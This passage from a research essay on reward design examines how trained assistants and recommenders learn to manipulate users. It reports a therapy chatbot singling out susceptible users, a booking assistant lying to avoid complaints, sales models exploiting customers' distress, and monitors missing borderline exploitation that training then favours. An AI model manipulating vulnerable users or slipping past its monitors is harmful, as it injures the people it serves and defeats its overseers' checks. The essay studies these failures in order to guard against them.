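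The evidence for this is weak. Some of the added instructions asked the model to increase dependence, so part of that rise is just the model following instructions. GPT-5.4 hardly changed under either set of instructions. Even before the additions, every model had a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. The simulated users had instructions to waver with a 30–60% probability when the assistant targeted a weakness, and the scoring model had instructions not to give zeros lightly. The result shows that one model's methods can change with its goal, but gives little indication of how often this happens.

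Constraints do not always push influence towards emotion. When Jiang and colleagues told the open-source models to hide the business's goal and write like a neutral adviser, the extra exploitation of distress fell from 6.7 points to 0.4, while the extra exploitation of financial strain stayed at about 10. An argument about costs fits the style of a neutral adviser better than an appeal to someone's anxiety does. A constraint seems to suppress the means of influence that it makes conspicuous.

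The instruction to respect autonomy reduced all five kinds of manipulation in the table for DeepSeek-V3.2, and the simulated users kept more of their own judgment. Evasive language and feigned neutrality became more common, though Yue and colleagues think this may reflect cautious wording rather than harm. Instructions can therefore help when a developer controls them. In the booking experiment, however, the ratings kept rewarding the assistant for avoiding complaints.

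### Can ratings stand in for the missing variables?

A designer might argue that nobody needs to list every human state, because users take all of them into account when they rate a reply. Someone whom a reply has frightened or misled can mark it down. It is reasonable to hope this works for harms that people notice at once, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants compared manipulative replies with neutral ones. They readily spotted false claims of authority and intrusive questions, but often took flattery, politeness and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour. Some accepted or even preferred replies they recognised as manipulative, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. The study was small and used prepared examples. People rating their own conversations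 would probably notice less manipulation.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort a user's view of reality, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. In separate data from users who had submitted feedback, moderate or severe cases of all three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies also did not reliably give lower scores to the replies in such cases.

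This finding is a correlation, and people who submit ratings may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues point out that it may also reflect a real wish to defer. But some users who sent personal messages written by the assistant later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating given when the message looked perfect would not reflect that regret.

In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. But moderate or severe cases of some kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A low overall rate also gives limited reassurance, because the simulated therapy chatbot learned to single out 2% of its users.

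Later ratings would capture some of the regret. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the failed update, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with lies that users soon discover, such as a false claim that a booking was made, but not with false beliefs that they never discover. It would also reward the assistant for making people depend on it, as long as they stayed satisfied. The retention measures in recommenders have the same weakness.

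### Monitors and finer labels

Monitoring adds information that the user lacks. A monitor can compare a reply with the failed booking, or detect that a therapy chatbot is encouraging theft. Williams and colleagues found that language models could detect blatant cases like the theft example. Filtering these cases out did not fully solve the problem in the therapy setting, because the assistant still learned to give harmful replies from the borderline conversations that the filter let through.

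Mixing in standard safety data worked worse, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. The therapy chatbot remained harmful but scored better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Even without the safety data, the harmful training had barely changed scores on those tests. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble messages from the users it had learned to exploit.

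Jiang and colleagues trained small models as monitors to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. The best monitor was right 79% of the time from the reply alone, compared with 50% for guessing and at most 62% for general-purpose language models asked to make the same judgment. The trained monitors missed more cases when the customer really was vulnerable, perhaps because comforting someone and exploiting their distress involve many of the same words.

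An auditor could usefully use a monitor with this accuracy, for example to choose which businesses to investigate. Using it to filter or score training data is riskier, because training would then favour the exploitative replies that the monitor misses, as it favoured questions about the weather in the booking experiment.

Finer labels are meant to split the reply, as in the business plan example, so that the designer can reward some parts and not others. A test by Jiang and colleagues shows that such labels have to describe how the reply relates to what the customer disclosed. For replies that promoted the business's option, they replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, so that "money is extremely tight" became "money is not an issue". In 4,226 cases, this changed whether the reply counted as exploitative, although its wording stayed the same. On these cases, a monitor that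 saw only the reply did no better than chance, while one that also saw the customer's message was right 96% of the time.

So classifying replies by their wording would not be enough, because the label has to depend on how the reply uses the person's situation. The 96% figure suggests that this is feasible when the customer has described the situation and the monitor has seen similar ones in training. These labels still describe the text, whereas a path-specific objective would need an estimate of the text's effect on the reader. The two can differ widely. In the policy conversations with Gemini 3 Pro, more than three times as many manipulative replies produced no detectable extra influence.

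The monitors also did worse on difficulties they had not seen. Jiang and colleagues trained them on three of the four kinds of disclosure and tested them on the fourth. They ranked an exploitative reply above a legitimate one 73% of the time, compared with 84% for monitors trained on the same number of examples covering all four kinds and 50% for guessing. What they had learned was therefore partly general, but they were weakest on human states the designer had failed to list, which is where a designer with an incomplete graph would most need them.

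GPT-6.1-sol's restraint suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce pressure they know how to test for. Its low score came from a test with two clear options and four kinds of disclosure. Someone would have to think of testing how it treats a customer who has just been bereaved, or who fears losing the right to stay in the country.

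## Testing a graph for missing routes

A designer who suspects that a graph is missing a route can start with the data the system already collects, which are the easiest to check. Leaving out an arrow sometimes implies a prediction that those data contradict.

### What existing data can reveal

Suppose the news feed's designer had drawn only the route from posts through opinion to clicks, with no direct arrow from posts to clicks. If this graph were right, users with the same opinion would click equally often on alarming and plain posts. But users who hold the opinion click on 50% of plain posts and 90% of alarming ones, so the graph must be wrong.

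This check assumes that nothing hidden affects both opinion and clicks. If some users are easier to persuade and also click more, posts and clicks may be related among users with the same opinion even when posts work only through opinion. Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Independence*, use a test, originally due to Pearl, that allows for such hidden causes. Applied to the news feed, it requires the designer to show users plain or alarming posts at random. If posts affect clicks only through opinion, then

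P(old opinion, no click | plain post) + P(old opinion, click | alarming post) ≤ 1.

A user who would keep the old opinion after either post would respond to both in the same way, so nobody can belong to both groups. The two groups together therefore can't exceed the whole population.

Suppose alarming posts frighten everyone but persuade only one user in ten. The first probability is 0.8 and the second is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. They add up to 1.34, which is more than 1, so there must be another route. If alarming posts persuaded seven users in ten, the sum would be 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.98, and the graph would pass even though anxiety had just as strong an effect. Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out another route.

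These tests can show that a graph needs a direct arrow from posts to clicks. The news feed's designer had already drawn that arrow, and with it the graph fits any possible data on posts, opinions and clicks. Such data therefore can't show that the arrow includes a route through anxiety.

A graph can also pass every test of independence and still be wrong. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) explains that two graphs implying the same independences are equally good for predicting one variable from another. Predicting the effects of every possible intervention requires the exact graph. A path-specific objective relies on hypothetical interventions, so a graph's good fit to past data is weak evidence that the objective will work.

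### Randomising what people see

An experiment can test for a missing arrow. The designer randomly assigns people to see posts from either the agent or a baseline policy, then compares the two groups on an outcome that the graph treats as unaffected, such as anxiety. The test should use the trained agent, because randomly chosen posts may include few of those that would earn the agent the most reward.

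This experiment tests only the first half of a route, from posts to anxiety, but showing that this half is missing is enough to rule out a control incentive on anxiety, because an agent has no control incentive on something it cannot affect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a similar result for intention: an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. If the experiment does find an effect on anxiety, it may be just a side effect, but the designer now knows to put anxiety in the graph.

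The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *p* is the usual rate of the outcome and *d* is the smallest shift worth detecting. The 16 comes from two conventional choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If 20% of users normally report feeling anxious, the formula gives these figures:

| Shift in the share of anxious users | People per group |
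|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1,024 |
| 1 percentage point | 25,600 |
| 0.2 percentage points | 640,000 |

Large platforms already run experiments of this size. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports a five-week experiment at Netflix with about a million users in each of eight groups. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) reports a month-long experiment on 516,201 users of one of Asia's largest video platforms.

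A platform records clicks automatically, but it usually has to ask people whether they are anxious. If one user in fifty answers a survey, the platform has to send it to 1.28 million people in each group to get 25,600 answers per group. The users whom the feed upset most may also have left the platform or be less willing to answer.

Harm to a small minority is hard to see in an average. The therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out 2% of its users. If a feed raised the rate of anxiety among 2% of users from 20% to 70% and did not affect anyone else, the overall rate would rise by only 1 point, and the test would need 25,600 people per group to detect this. A few dozen would be enough if the designer knew which users to ask.

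Measuring many outcomes also makes false alarms more likely. With twenty outcomes and a 5% risk on each, the designer should expect one false alarm even if the graph is right. Dividing the 5% among the twenty outcomes reduces this risk, but it raises the 16 in the formula to about 30, so detecting a 1-point shift then takes about 48,000 people per group.

Some effects build up slowly. If a feed raised anxiety by 0.2 points a month, a one-month experiment would need 640,000 people per group, but a five-month experiment would need only 25,600. Each person would have to stay in the same group throughout.

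Measuring an early sign of an outcome, instead of waiting for the outcome itself, can mislead. Ambuehl and colleagues give an example from medicine, where researchers studying salt may use blood pressure as a stand-in for longevity. Salt may have a correlation of 0.7 with blood pressure, and blood pressure a correlation of 0.7 with longevity, even though salt and longevity are uncorrelated. Someone who assumes that salt affects longevity only through blood pressure would multiply the two figures and infer a correlation of about 0.5. A designer who treated time spent online as an early sign of distress could make the same mistake.

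Consent is harder to handle than sample size. The 516,201 people in the video experiment did not know which group they were in. Withholding this seems defensible when comparing two ways of picking videos, but less so when the researchers suspect that one version makes people anxious. Asking for consent limits the study to volunteers, and telling them its purpose may change their answers. A company could reduce the problem by giving some users a feed that is less optimised for clicks than the current one, so that the experiment removes a suspected harm.

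An experiment also misses any outcome that nobody thinks to measure. Open-ended questions may suggest new outcomes, and so may asking the agent or reading its internal variables. If the company keeps the groups separate and records who was in each, it can still compare them on an outcome that somebody thinks of a year later.

### Bounding what remains

Finding no difference doesn't prove that an effect is zero. If the two groups of 25,600 report the same rate of anxiety, the true difference could still be about 0.7 percentage points in either direction. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an undetected effect would have to be to change the conclusion.

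For the news feed, the route changes the score by the rise in the share of anxious users multiplied by the extra clicks from each anxious user. A user can click on a post only once, so each anxious user adds at most 1 click per post, and the route adds at most 0.007 clicks per post. If alarming posts lose 0.01 clicks because some users find them tiresome, the agent still prefers plain posts.

With only 1,024 people per group, the rise in anxiety could be as large as 3.5 points. The designer would then have to show that anxiety adds less than about 0.3 clicks per anxious user, but in this example it adds 0.4.

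The calculation assumes that alarming posts don't calm anyone. If they calmed some users and alarmed others, the effects could average out to zero and still change the number of clicks. The calculation also covers only a single post. If one alarming post kept users anxious for ten rounds, the gain could reach 0.07 clicks and outweigh the loss of 0.01.

Unlisted states can't be measured one at a time, but the direct arrow limits their combined effect. In the news feed, the direct effect is 0.4 clicks, so unlisted states can add at most 0.4 clicks in total, unless something else in the same arrow reduces clicks. A designer looking for missing states should therefore start with the posts that have the largest direct effect.

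It also helps to know whether more data of the same kind would narrow the range. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* separates the uncertainty that more records could remove from the rest. One of its examples estimates how having more than two children affects whether a mother works. With data on 92,000 families, the range that more records could not narrow was −0.57 to 0.36. Parents are more likely to have a third child if their first two are the same sex. When the data recorded whether they were, that range shrank to −0.33 to 0.22, even though the data covered only 2,000 families.

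The extra variable in that example helps with hidden causes of both the action and the outcome, a problem that randomising posts already solves. In the news feed, the hidden variable lies between the action and the outcome. The practical advice is still similar. A designer with millions of logged clicks will learn more by measuring something new than by logging more clicks.

### Extra arrows and missing arrows

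Designers who are unsure about an arrow usually do better to draw it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that there is no incentive without a chain of arrows, but only for systems that fit the graph, so a missing arrow can hide a real incentive. An extra arrow can cause a false alarm, because *Agent Incentives* proves only that a chain permits an incentive, using an invented system in which each variable copies the one before.

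*Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* tested the effect of adding false arrows. The results fit this pattern, since the extra arrows made the bounds wider but not wrong. The paper did not test removing arrows, but the first extra arrow gives some idea of what would happen. If that arrow were real, a designer who left it out would conclude that the action helps, even though the data would also be consistent with harm.

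These bounds concern the size of an effect, but an incentive depends on whether the effect reaches the reward at all. The result therefore supports adding doubtful arrows, but it does not show how often a missing arrow would hide an incentive.

Rahman and colleagues studied the same asymmetry in root-cause analysis, which compares records from before and after a fault to find which parts of a system changed. In their example, W and X have changed and Z has not. If the graph has too few arrows, changes in W and X alone cannot explain the data, so the analysis rules out the correct answer and identifies W, X and Z as changed. If the graph has too many arrows, a change in W alone may explain the data, and the analysis can establish only that W changed.

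They also tested their method on simulated faults. Given the true graph, it identified exactly the right set of causes in 88% of cases in one run and 84% in another. The rate was 84% when they added 50% more arrows, all false, and 76% when they deleted half the arrows. Only the deletion made a statistically significant difference.

In an incentive analysis, the two kinds of error have the opposite consequences. Missing arrows led the root-cause analysis to identify a part that wasn't at fault, but they lead an incentive analysis to overlook one that is. Root-cause analysis has to explain a change in the data, so if the graph rules out the true explanation, it must find another. An incentive analysis has no such change to explain, so if an arrow is missing, the chain ends there and nothing prompts the designer to look further.

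There is a limit to how many arrows can usefully be added to the graph. As the mobile game showed, an agent has nothing useful left to optimise when every human state is held fixed.

### Measuring changes in preferences

A designer could instead estimate how a recommender will change people and penalise the changes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this before releasing the system. They trained a model on past recommendations and choices to predict each user's next preferences, then used it to simulate how preferences would change under a new recommender.

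They choose two "safe shifts" for comparison, no change in preferences and the change that would occur under random recommendations, without trying to say which preferences are good. The recommender's score is the sum of three numbers: how much the chosen items appeal to users with the preferences they now have, how much they would appeal to users with their original preferences, and how much they would appeal to users with the preferences they would have had after random recommendations. The next table compares a recommender trained only for long-term engagement with one trained on the sum.

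| Appeal of the chosen items, judged by | Trained for engagement | Trained on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Users' actual preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The first recommender led users to like things that would not have appealed to them before. The second reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company might consider it large. The second recommender still had an incentive to change users' preferences because actual engagement remained part of its score. The other two terms only weakened this incentive, whereas a path-specific objective removes it from the score.

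These recommenders learned directly from the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained and scored the recommenders with their learned model of users, the ranking was still correct, but the engagement-only recommender scored 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. Most of the error came from the estimate of how preferences would have changed under random recommendations. A company that relied on the estimated score to decide whether a system was acceptable could therefore be badly misled, even if it could trust the ranking.

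The method needs no graph of how preferences change, which helps when a route is missing. It needs past data from varied recommenders and a rule for how choices follow from preferences. In the news feed, frightened users click on alarming posts, and the rule wrongly treats those clicks as evidence that they like such posts. If fear builds up over time, the method registers a change in preferences and applies a penalty, even though nobody listed anxiety as a variable. If each headline frightens users at once, they appear to have liked alarming posts all along, so the method applies no penalty.

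Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, because nobody can directly observe real users' preferences and check the estimates against them. They expected real preferences to change in more complicated ways, for instance through beliefs about the world. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Later work has mostly looked for better models of users. Carroll and colleagues learn such models from data, whereas *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) starts from a model in existing research, in which people move towards views close to those they already hold. *SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to simulate users. After a recommender had shown 50 simulated users only action and horror films, they tended to rate such films higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This matches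 a known effect of repeated exposure on people, but the language models may have been trained on descriptions of that effect, and *SimUSER* calls for more validation.

### When experience corrects a wrong graph

A designer with an incomplete graph may notice the mistake once the system is in use. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies when this happens, using a mathematical model of a decision-maker who acts on a wrong causal model and revises it when the results don't fit.

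In one example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. His causal model has no variable for people breeding snakes, so he expects the cobras to disappear. But people breed cobras for the bounty, some escape, and the number of cobras goes up. His model had ruled this out, so he has to revise it, and he withdraws the bounty.

In another example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as both the tribe's model and the correct one predict. Skipping the ritual once would expose the mistake, but the tribe never tries it because the risk seems terrible to them.

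The news feed's designer is more like the tribe. The direct arrow from posts to clicks allows an effect of any size, so the high number of clicks on alarming posts is no surprise. Without that arrow, the designer would be in the governor's position, because the clicks would contradict the graph. Experience therefore tends to correct graphs with definite predictions, if the designer's own choices test those predictions. Randomly giving some users a different feed is like skipping the ritual on some days.

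Random variation can prevent a decision-maker from settling on any choice. In a third example from Halpern and colleagues, two options each succeed half the time, but the decision-maker believes that one of them succeeds 75% of the time and is unsure which. Whichever option she uses succeeds only half the time, so she eventually decides that the other is better, and she keeps switching forever. No single result contradicts her beliefs, because either option can succeed or fail on any try. Clicks and survey answers also vary randomly.

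Acting on a wrong graph can also change the evidence. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a person who takes a supplement that hides a symptom of a disease and wrongly believes that the symptom causes the disease. When she doesn't take it, the symptom and the disease occur together, so she concludes that the supplement must work. When she always takes it, the link disappears, so she concludes that it is useless. She ends up taking it some of the time. She could find her mistake by comparing how often she is ill with and without the supplement, but in the model she never questions her graph. A company that treated complaints as the cause of users' distress could make a similar mistake if its assistant learned to discourage complaints. Comparing distress between randomly chosen groups would reveal the error, whatever the company believed about complaints.

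Halpern and colleagues also consider a decision-maker who knows her model may be incomplete but doesn't know what is missing. She assigns a value to being surprised and estimates how likely each action is to surprise her. In their model, this makes exploration attractive only when she expects little from the familiar options, so a company whose feed was already getting plenty of clicks would have little reason to explore.
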